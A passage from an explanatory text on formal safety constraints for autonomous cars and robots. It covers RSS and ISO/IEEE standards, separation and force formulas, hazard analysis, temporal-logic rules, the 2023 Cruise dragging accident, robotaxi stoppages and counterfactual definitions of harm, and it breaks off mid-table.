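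RSS also covers cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. Under its last rule, a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. This rule is harder to write as a region of states because it involves comparing possible outcomes.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, because they determine what every driver may assume about others. A higher value of b_f, the hardest braking assumed of the vehicle ahead, covers more of what could happen but makes the car drive more cautiously. With no limit on b_f, the car must treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally.

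In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard on these assumptions. It lists common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, and the quantities that a developer must bound in each. When a car follows another road user, for example, the developer must bound how hard that road user might brake. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane changes and more types of road user.

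The standard does not give numerical values for its bounds. In slides on the draft, IEEE (2022) wrote them as symbols, such as β_max for maximum deceleration, and defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible, with a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The slides cite a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. They also cite a United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems, which treats braking by the automated car at more than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. According to the slides, these were the only such assumptions in regulation in January 2022.

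Measurements also do not determine what speed a car should assume for pedestrians. The same slides list published speeds ranging from an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4, an elite sprinter's pace, for someone running across a junction. A car that assumed the maximum at every kerb would have to drive very slowly through town, but assuming the average would leave it unprepared for a child chasing a ball.

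A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers methods for choosing and validating values during development and testing. Developers therefore seem to choose most of these values, except where a regulation sets them. IEEE's working group states that the 2022 standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. For example, a car that keeps 40 metres from every vehicle it detects can still hit one it fails to detect.

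### Robots beside workers

Rules for industrial robots also have to account for how fast a person might approach. For nearly a decade the main guidance was ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It supplemented ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates the specification. The formula for the distance between robot and person is now in a binding annex. The limits on force and pressure are in an informative annex, which is formally non-binding, although the main text refers to it and requires contact measurements.

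ISO (2025) still describes the older document as a complement to the new edition. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, a catalogue entry, lists a project that began in June 2025 to revise the older document's data on how much contact the human body can tolerate.

One method, *speed and separation monitoring*, aims to stop the robot before anyone reaches it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula:

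*S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.*

S_p is the minimum separation. S_h is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops, S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

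Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use values that make a convenient example. A person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. A single margin of 0.25 metres stands in for the last three terms. If the robot arm moves towards the person at 1 metre per second, it needs 0.4 seconds to stop after reacting:

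- person's movement: 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m
- robot's movement while reacting: 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 m
- robot's braking distance: 1²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m
- margin: 0.25 m

The total is 1.48 metres, and the person's movement accounts for more than half of it. A controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. At 1 metre, the robot may approach at about 0.56 metres per second, and at 0.49 metres it must be at rest. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler scheme with two zones around the robot. The robot runs at full speed while both are clear, slows in proportion as someone crosses the outer zone, and stops when they enter the inner one.

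The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is an assumption, like the front car's braking in RSS. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the robot in the example needs 2.25 metres instead of 1.48. Researchers choose quite different speeds. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, while Himmelsbach and colleagues also calculate distances for 2.5. More questionably, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* leaves out the robot's braking distance because its system is meant to avoid stopping. In the example, that would remove 20 centimetres that the robot needs if it does have to stop.

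Cautious values slow the work down. In 15,000-second simulations by Parma and colleagues, a robot that followed the standard speed limit completed only 41 laps of its task. A robot with a control barrier function, which predicted the closest approach from the person's measured acceleration, completed 994 but strayed far from its planned path. The team then developed another controller that limits such detours. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and the fixed margin has to cover any error.

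Himmelsbach and colleagues tried to save time by adding a variable to the state: whether an approaching object is a person or a machine. Their robot uses a thermal camera to decide which it is, and sets S_h to zero for a machine. In their example, this cuts the minimum separation from 1.48 to 0.60 metres. They note that mistaking a warm machine for a person only wastes time. Mistaking a person for a machine removes most of the protection. One of their two cameras could not reliably distinguish a person from the background at more than 2 metres.

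The other method, *power and force limiting*, permits contact but limits how hard it may be. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that engineers convert the permitted force into a cap on the robot's speed. They model the body part as a spring with stiffness k, which absorbs energy F²/(2k) before the force reaches its limit F. The energy of the impact is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed and μ combines the moving masses of robot and body part (1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h). Setting the two equal gives

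*v_max = F/√(μ·k).*

With invented round numbers of F = 100 newtons, k = 50,000 newtons per metre and μ = 5 kilograms, the robot may move at 0.2 metres per second.

This changes the failure set from any contact with a person to contact that is too hard, and the threshold depends on the part of the body. Hartmann and colleagues report limits for 29 body regions. The limits also depend on whether the body part can recoil from the impact or the robot traps it against a surface. A slow needle could stay within the force limit and still injure someone, so the standard also limits pressure and recommends rounded edges and soft surfaces.

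These rules give little direct help to designers of the delivery robot in the corridor. ISO 10218-2 excludes service robots in places open to the public, consumer products, and the hazards that arise when a robot arm travels on a mobile platform. The designers can borrow the formulas, but they have to identify the other relevant hazards themselves.

### Deriving constraints from a hazard analysis

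One way to search for hazards is *systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats the machine, its controllers and its operators as a control loop and looks for accidents that result from poor control, even when no component breaks. For each command, or *control action*, the analyst asks what would happen if

- nobody gave the command, or it had no effect;
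- someone gave it when it was unsafe;
- it came too early or too late;
- it stopped too soon or went on for too long.

An analyst working through these questions by hand can overlook combinations, so *FSTPA-I* (Asare, Lach and Stankovic, 2013) turns this step into a procedure that a computer could carry out. The engineer lists the state variables and their possible values, the control actions that change them, the impossible states and events, and the safety constraints. The procedure then builds a diagram of all permitted behaviour, alters one control action at a time, and checks whether the altered diagram contains a forbidden state or event.

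Their small example is a high-energy power source behind a door. The door can be open or closed and the power can be on or off, so there are four states. The dangerous state is the one with the door open and the power on. The controller can't avoid this state altogether because it needs a moment to detect that someone has opened the door, so the constraint allows the state for at most a short time, t_safe.

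If the controller never sends the command to switch off the power, an open door leaves the operator exposed for longer than t_safe. If the controller can switch the power on at any time, it may do so while the door is open. The operator might also start closing the door while the power is on and stop halfway, and a half-closed door still counts as open. From these cases, an engineer can derive that the controller must cut the power within t_safe of the door opening and must not switch it on until the door is fully closed.

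Asare and colleagues also applied the method to a Japanese cargo spacecraft, the HTV, which astronauts catch with a robotic arm at the International Space Station. They described the spacecraft with seven variables, such as whether it is drifting freely and whether the arm has captured it. This gives 192 combinations, with 14 possible transitions from each. An earlier team had analysed the same manoeuvre by hand. The formal method found the same hazards and some causes the team had missed. For example, one command allows the craft to detach from its grapple fixture. The team had concluded that sending this command too late would only delay the capture. Asare and colleagues showed that if the command comes after the capture has begun, the craft may be unable to detach in an emergency.

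The method is thorough only for the variables the engineer lists. Asare and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still decide on the safety constraints largely by hand. Suppose the power source in their example stores a charge for a minute after someone switches it off. The two-variable model treats "open, off" as safe, so the procedure would not flag the danger to an operator who opens the door within that minute and touches a live terminal. It would find the danger only if the engineer added a third variable for stored charge.

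### Warning states

After a hazard analysis has produced a constraint, designers must decide when to intervene. At the French robotics laboratory LAAS-CNRS, Machin and colleagues (2014) developed a method that defines *warning states*, which the machine must pass through to get from a safe state to a catastrophic one. A separate safety monitor acts while the machine is in a warning state.

Suppose the delivery robot must never travel at 0.5 metres per second or more with its hatch open, because parcels could fall out. A designer can divide speed into three bands: slow (below 0.4), near the limit (0.4 to 0.5) and fast (0.5 or more). If only one variable changes at a time, and speed moves only to a neighbouring band, the six combinations are as follows:

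| | Slow | Near the limit | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch closed | Safe | Safe | **Warning**: lock the hatch |
| Hatch open | Safe | **Warning**: brake | Catastrophic |

The two warning states need different interventions because the robot can reach the catastrophic state either by speeding up or by opening the hatch. Because the table is small, software can check every path through it to confirm that the interventions block the catastrophic state and still let the robot do its work.

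The warning band is a rough approximation, set by hand, of the edge of the safe set. It must be wide enough for the intervention to take effect. If the robot can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to apply the brakes, the robot can gain 0.1 metres per second in that time, which is the full width of the band in the example. The method also relies on the interventions being safe, but braking or locking a hatch can sometimes do harm.

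### Rules that depend on the past

Some rules concern what happened earlier, or for how long. *Signal temporal logic* is a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and distance, with explicit time intervals. RSS's braking rule, with the figures used above, looks like this in the notation:

*□( □[0, 0.5] gap < d_min → ◇[0.5, 0.5] (braking ≥ 4 ∨ speed = 0) )*

The arrow means "if … then". Whenever the gap has been too small for half a second, the car must be braking at 4 metres per second squared or more, or have stopped. The monitor needs a timer as well as the current gap and speed, because a car that isn't braking has not yet broken the rule if the gap became too small only a tenth of a second ago.

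Arechiga (2019), in *Specifying Safety of Autonomous Vehicles in Signal Temporal Logic*, used this logic to write contracts for driving software at the Toyota Research Institute. If every road user follows the contracts, including people who have never agreed to them, no collisions occur. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out to prove the same guarantee for RSS. Arechiga gives preliminary evidence that the contracts are no more restrictive than existing guidelines for safe human driving. Because the notation is precise, engineers can also use the contracts to score how well driving software performs.

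A kitchen robot needs a longer memory to follow a rule such as "after touching raw chicken, touch no plate until the gripper is washed". Two robots might each hold an empty gripper 10 centimetres above a plate, with identical positions and speeds. One has just put down a raw chicken breast and the other a loaf of bread. Only the robot that held the bread may pick up the plate, but a rule defined as a set of allowed positions and speeds cannot allow one robot and forbid the other.

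The remedy is Lamport's extra variable, as with the code for the hatch. Add a bit c to the state, with the value 0 at the start. It becomes 1 when the gripper touches raw chicken, returns to 0 when the robot washes the gripper, and otherwise keeps its value. The rule is now an invariant on the enlarged state:

*□ ¬(c = 1 ∧ touching a plate),*

where ¬ means "not". A safety filter can enforce this with the methods used for collisions. While c is 1, plates become obstacles. If the gripper moves at 0.2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the filter must start braking at least 2 centimetres from a plate. When c returns to 0, the constraint disappears. The rule doesn't require the robot ever to wash its gripper, since a robot that leaves the plates alone does no harm.

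One bit is enough because, after any possible history, the robot either may touch plates or must wash first. Histories that leave it in the same situation permit the same future behavior, so the monitor doesn't need to distinguish between them.

The same reasoning covers any safety property written in ordinary temporal logic with a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever still has to hold. The new formula is an "and/or" combination of parts of the original one. If the original has n parts, there are at most 2^(2^n) combinations with different meanings, so 2^n bits are enough to record which one applies. Most rules need far fewer bits. The kitchen rule alternates between two formulas, the original rule alone and the original rule with "no plate until washed" added.

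Time limits take more memory. If the robot must have washed its gripper within the last ten minutes, a monitor that checks ten times a second has to count up to 6,000 steps, which takes 13 bits. No fixed number of bits is enough for a rule like Schneider's running sum.

This mathematics shows that a suitable memory exists for a given rule, but the designer still has to know which events to remember. Suppose the robot touches raw chicken, opens the fridge, washes its gripper, opens the fridge again and picks up a plate. The bit c is then 0, so the robot has obeyed the rule, but it may have carried bacteria from the fridge handle to the plate. To catch this, the designer would have to think of the handle and every other surface that the robot might contaminate, and add a bit for each. Twenty surfaces give more than a million combinations of bits.

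### Learning what to remember

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, tested whether a neural network could learn which parts of the past matter for safety. A constraint is non-Markovian if the present state and action are not enough to determine whether it holds. They gave the network recorded trajectories labeled "safe" or "unsafe", but not the rule behind the labels.

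The network reads a trajectory step by step and updates a list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far. At each step it also estimates the probability that the behaviour is still safe. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so one clearly unsafe step makes that probability low. A second program then learns to control the robot, using both the current state and the summary. It is trained to maximise reward while keeping the share of safe trajectories above a target.

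All the tasks were simulated. In one, a walking robot had to move forward quickly while keeping its average speed over the last 50 steps below a limit. In another, a small car had to drive in circles and spend no more than three of the last 20 steps outside a permitted zone. For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 trajectories from a program that learned without any safety constraint, and labelled them with a script. The network classified between 97% and 99% of trajectories correctly.

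The target was for 90% of test trajectories to obey the true rule from start to finish. In the main tests, the full method learned to satisfy the constraints and still performed well, while the unconstrained program earned more reward but behaved unsafely. Low and Kumar also tested a version whose controller could not see the summary of the past. It did worse on three tasks, including the walking robot and the circling car, but performed decently on almost all the tasks. They suggest it learned indirect links between the current state and the history. This is plausible for an average speed, since a robot that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago, but a gripper's position is much weaker evidence of whether it touched chicken five minutes earlier.

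The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover a rule from examples under favourable conditions. The script that labelled the trajectories already contained the rule, and the recorded state included the speeds and positions it refers to. In a kitchen, a person would have to recognise the contaminated plate to label the trajectory, and the robot would have to record what it had touched. The 90% target is also much weaker than an invariant, since a kitchen robot could meet it and still contaminate plates in one session out of ten.

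## When does a designated safe state cause harm?

Most of the methods described so far rely on a manoeuvre that ends in a harmless condition. The delivery robot brakes, the robot arm stops before a worker reaches it, and the controller cuts the power when someone opens the door. Engineers call this final condition a *fallback state*. In functional safety, the field that deals with faults in control systems, it is usually called a *safe state*. Designers choose it in advance so that the machine has a simple response ready when something goes wrong.

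### Stopping behind a fence

For an industrial robot inside a fence, a safe state is easy to choose. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

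Cutting the power works even if the software and sensors have failed. Engineers can also wire the circuit so that a broken cable triggers the stop.

Stopping the robot is safe here for three reasons. It stays at rest without power, as long as brakes hold up any raised load. The fence keeps people and vehicles from running into it. And nobody outside the factory needs it to move, so an unnecessary stop only reduces production. If any of these facts changes, stopping can injure someone.

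### Machines that need power to stand

A humanoid robot can't stay upright without power, because its motors must constantly correct its balance. Suppose a robot is 1.6 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms, with its mass spread evenly along its height. If its joints lock when the power goes, it topples like a pole. Its head then reaches the floor at

*v = √(3·g·L),*

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the robot's height. This gives about 6.9 metres per second, faster than an object dropped from the same height. The fall releases about 470 joules, and the robot can hit anyone within 1.6 metres of its feet. With limp joints it would crumple instead and reach less far, but 60 kilograms of metal would still come down.

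Freezing in mid-stride doesn't help either. To stop, a walking robot must put a foot far enough ahead of its body, and if it locks its joints before taking that step, it falls forward. In the simplest model of balance, that distance is v·√(l/g), where v is the walking speed, l is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, with the centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the foot has to land about 30 centimetres ahead.

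A humanoid therefore needs something closer to a category 1 stop. It should take a last step, crouch or sit down, and only then cut the power. This is a backup manoeuvre like those used in safety filters, and it needs working motors, balance sensors and software for a second or more. The designer must make all of these very dependable or keep people out of falling distance.

In 2025, ISO was in the early stages of drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they walk or balance on wheels. The standard did not yet give manufacturers a settled rule on what should replace the power cut.

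### The Cruise accident

For driverless cars, the counterpart of the safe state is the *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading, because the risk need not be minimal and SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, states that safety is outside its scope.

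A car can reach this condition in several ways. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked them by how much driving ability a faulty car still had. A car with a moderate fault would pull over, while one that had lost its main driving system would stop quickly in its lane. Cruise also had rules for what a car should do after a collision, and those rules led to a severe injury.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

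Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are from Exponent's analysis and start when the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h. The Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h in the next lane. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. This is the last moment at which a braking command could prevent contact. |
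| −0.3 s | The car's software correctly classifies her for the last time. |
| −0.25 s | The software detects an occupied space ahead and commands the car to brake and steer right. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h. The software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops, with the woman underneath. |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her along. |
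| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggers another fallback. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

The car drove on because its software chose an "outermost lane stop", which moved it out of traffic, over an emergency stop, which would have kept it where it was. The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it selected the outermost lane stop.

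The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The software also stopped classifying the person as a pedestrian, but according to Exponent this did not change the response, because the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person.

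The car lacked the crucial information that someone lay under it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the response as depending on factors such as the other road users involved, the location of the impact and its apparent severity. None of these establishes whether the space under the car is clear. A safety filter that checked only for tracked objects in the car's path would also have approved the manoeuvre.

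A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should also wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

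Koopman's rule needs only one bit of memory, like the rule about raw chicken in the kitchen. The bit becomes 1 when the car may have struck a person, and returns to 0 only when the car or its remote staff have located that person. While the bit is 1, the car stays still. The software would only have had to detect that it had lost track of the woman, not that she was under the car.

After the accident, Cruise estimated that this defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of discovering the problem in that distance was about 5% to 40%, so ordinary test driving could easily have missed it. Cruise developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary.

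The California DMV suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the accident. According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), pulling over increased the woman's risk of further injury and may have caused such injury. The DMV also accused Cruise of failing to disclose that the car had moved again.

### Cars that stop in the way

Before the accident, Cruise had faced strong criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design in which cars moved out of traffic without waiting for help.

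Mission Local (2023) reported that the San Francisco Fire Department had documented 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work by 8 August 2023. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives a later count of 74. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* reports that robotaxis twice blocked fire station driveways, and another station had to send an ambulance to a medical emergency. One robotaxi sat motionless in a one-way street, forcing a fire engine to back up and take another route to a burning building.

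These counts measure harm from fallback states imperfectly. They include cars that drove into emergency scenes as well as cars that stopped. They may also miss some stops, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars had impeded emergency crews (City and County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of the incidents had harmed a person. Such harm is hard to prove, since a patient who dies after a delayed ambulance arrives might have died anyway.

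A stopped car can block an ambulance while satisfying every constraint on its speed and its distance from other people. Unlike the fenced robot, it occupies space that other people need.

The problem grows when many cars stop for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks, and Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets. Waymo (2025) explained that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent requests faster than staff could answer them.

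Such a backlog can build up quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. If 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. If 100 requests arrive every minute, 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes. On a normal day, with 30 requests a minute, the same system would seem to work well.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended its service earlier. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing the road might therefore require freeing them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park.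 It then announced an update to make the cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out, Smart Cities Dive reported.

A larger failure followed in China on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) attributed the safety stops to a suspected system failure. Gioino (2026) reported that some cars halted on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

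A car can also stop without a fallback rule triggering the stop. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). Days later, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, said it had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). Texas has responded to similar incidents with rules that require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

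### The case for stopping

None of these incidents shows that the cars should have kept driving. A car that can't interpret a junction may kill someone if it crosses at speed, whereas a stopped car can't drive into anyone. In the Cruise accident, staying put after the impact would have been the right fallback. The stop that the wheel mismatch triggered also limited the harm. Without it, Koopman notes, the car might have dragged the woman up to 30 metres.

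Whether to stop depends on the alternatives. Suppose that driving on has a probability p of causing a crash with harm C, while stopping has a probability q of causing a delay or collision with harm B. Stopping is better on average if

*q·B < p·C.*

If the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 from driving on cautiously (p) and 1 in 10,000 from stopping (q), and the two harms are equally severe, then stopping is ten times safer. But q depends on what the other cars do. If 200 cars stop during a blackout, when the streets are congested and emergency crews are busy, q might rise to 1 in 500 for each car. Driving on cautiously would then be safer, even though nothing about the individual car has changed.

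The available statistics support part of the defence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians; five involved a collision and three an injury. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) mentions Waymo's data showing that its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. These figures are good evidence about crashes, but they do not count patients whose ambulances arrive late.

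### Redefining safety

Existing standards can also leave out such a patient, a problem Koopman and Widen trace to definitions. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Harm means physical injury to people, and a hazard must come from "malfunctioning behavior". A robotaxi that stops exactly as its designers intended has not malfunctioned, so the definition of a hazard does not naturally cover an ambulance stuck behind it.

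Two other standards go further. ISO 21448 adds hazards that arise from incomplete requirements or technical limitations, although it still concentrates on crashes. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, counts damage to property and the environment among the losses. Koopman and Widen propose broader definitions:

| Term | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Absence of unreasonable risk | Meeting all safety constraints, with a documented argument to support this |
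| Harm or loss | Physical injury to people | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and wider costs to society |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Probability of a loss or pattern of losses, and its importance to the people concerned |

A *safety constraint* here is any limit that the people affected place on risk or on other aspects of the system. It can be a rule about states. For example, one rule might require a robotaxi to leave the travel lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, even if the software predicts no collision. Another might keep it off a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

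Other constraints apply to the whole fleet. Eleven of the 74 incidents occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district of San Francisco. A safety filter that monitors only its own car cannot enforce a limit on how much risk a company may concentrate in one neighbourhood, because that risk depends on the trajectories of all the company's cars.

Under Koopman and Widen's new definition, a low overall accident rate can satisfy one constraint without excusing a breach of another. They imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Many people would find it unacceptable despite the lower average harm.

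They also want the definition of safety to cover what happens outside a system's operational design domain. A human pilot is supposed to avoid weather that the aircraft can't handle, but a driverless car has no one on board to make that judgement, so the car itself must refuse an unsuitable trip. It must also respond acceptably if a sudden downpour takes it outside its limits, which requires recognising that it has left them. If its training data included too few people in yellow clothing, for instance, the software might fail to recognise a construction worker directing traffic and so not start a fallback.

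These definitions make blocked ambulances a safety issue, but they don't settle what a car should do when constraints conflict. Suppose a robotaxi hits someone and stops in front of a fire engine. One rule requires it to clear the lane, and another forbids it to move until someone has found the injured person. The designer still has to decide which rule takes priority. Koopman and Widen accept that designers can't assess every such risk before deployment, and they rely on lessons from the field to fill the gaps. If nobody at Cruise had thought of a person trapped under the car, designers following that approach would have added the missing rule only after the accident.

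## Can harm be defined by comparing outcomes instead of listing harmful states?

Designers can add a rule after each accident, but nobody can tell when the list of harmful states is complete. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general definition of harm. They compare what happened with a baseline, such as the situation before the machine acted or what would have happened if it had acted differently.

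Another reason to compare outcomes is that the same state can come about in different ways. Suppose a warehouse robot is standing next to a worker with a broken arm. The robot may have knocked her down, or it may have broken her arm while pulling her out of the path of a forklift. Or she may have fallen on the stairs before the robot arrived. A state variable for "arm broken" has the same value in all three cases. Added memory, like the kitchen robot's bit for raw chicken, would show that she was already injured when the robot arrived. But it cannot record whether the forklift would have hit her if the robot had stayed still, because that never happened.

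### Comparing with the initial state

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the machine receives its orders. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, used this baseline to formalise part of Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a program told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files.

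They proposed two kinds of constraint. Let W₀ be the initial state, W₁ to Wₙ the states after each action in a plan, and C a condition that can apply to many objects, such as "file f is compressed".

- *dont-disturb(C)*: for every object, if C is true in W₀, it is also true in each of W₁ to Wₙ.
- *restore(C)*: for every object, if C is true in W₀, it is also true in Wₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false.

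Constraints of the first kind override orders, so the program must refuse a task that it can't complete without breaking one. The second kind concerns tidiness and gives way to orders. For example, a program that opens compressed files to search them must compress them again afterwards, unless the user wanted them uncompressed.

For the disk-cleaning program, a suitable constraint is *dont-disturb*(f is on the backup tape, or f still exists). When the program considers deleting a file called paper.tex, it compares the effect of the deletion with the constraint and determines that the deletion is a violation if paper.tex is not on the tape. It can then copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free space. If there is none, it refuses the order.

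Neither constraint requires the program to fix problems that existed at the start. If a user's files should be private but one is already readable, the program need not protect that file, but it must avoid exposing more. This also prevents the constraints from contradicting each other. The ordinary rules "all files are compressed" and "no files are compressed" conflict as soon as there is a file. As *dont-disturb* constraints they are compatible, because compressed files stay compressed and uncompressed files stay uncompressed. A program that changes nothing satisfies any set of such constraints. Weld and Etzioni note that no algorithm can always determine whether a set of ordinary rules is consistent.

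They assume that the program has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. The second assumption matters most here because it makes the initial state the same as the state that would have existed had the program done nothing. In a warehouse with moving forklifts, the two can differ. Under a constraint not to disturb "the worker's arm is intact", the fall on the stairs is rightly not a violation, and knocking her down rightly is. But the rescue is also a violation, even if she would otherwise have died.

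The definitions don't cover Asimov's clause about inaction either. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints so that the machine would also prevent humans from violating them. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. The machine might tidy up while someone was still working, or neglect its tasks to look for dangers.

### Comparing with a default action

In a changing world, a better baseline is what would have happened if the machine had acted differently. The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is of this kind: an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare the action a with a chosen default action ā, which may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following standard practice. If the circumstances are x and the outcome is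 y, the harm is

*h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}.*

U measures how good the result is for the person. The sum covers every outcome y′ that the default could have led to, and P is the probability that it would have led to y′, given what actually happened. The maximum ensures that only losses count. A matching formula for benefit counts only gains.

Suppose the worker's utility is 1 if she is unhurt, 0.6 with a broken arm and 0 if she dies, and the default is for the robot to stay still. If the robot knocked her down, she would have been unhurt by default, so the harm is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If she fell on the stairs, she would have broken her arm anyway, so the harm is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. For the rescue, suppose the forklift had a 90% chance of killing her and a 10% chance of stopping in time. The harm is then 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the benefit is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

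Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show what outcome statistics leave out. Half of patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are equal, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it.

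| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
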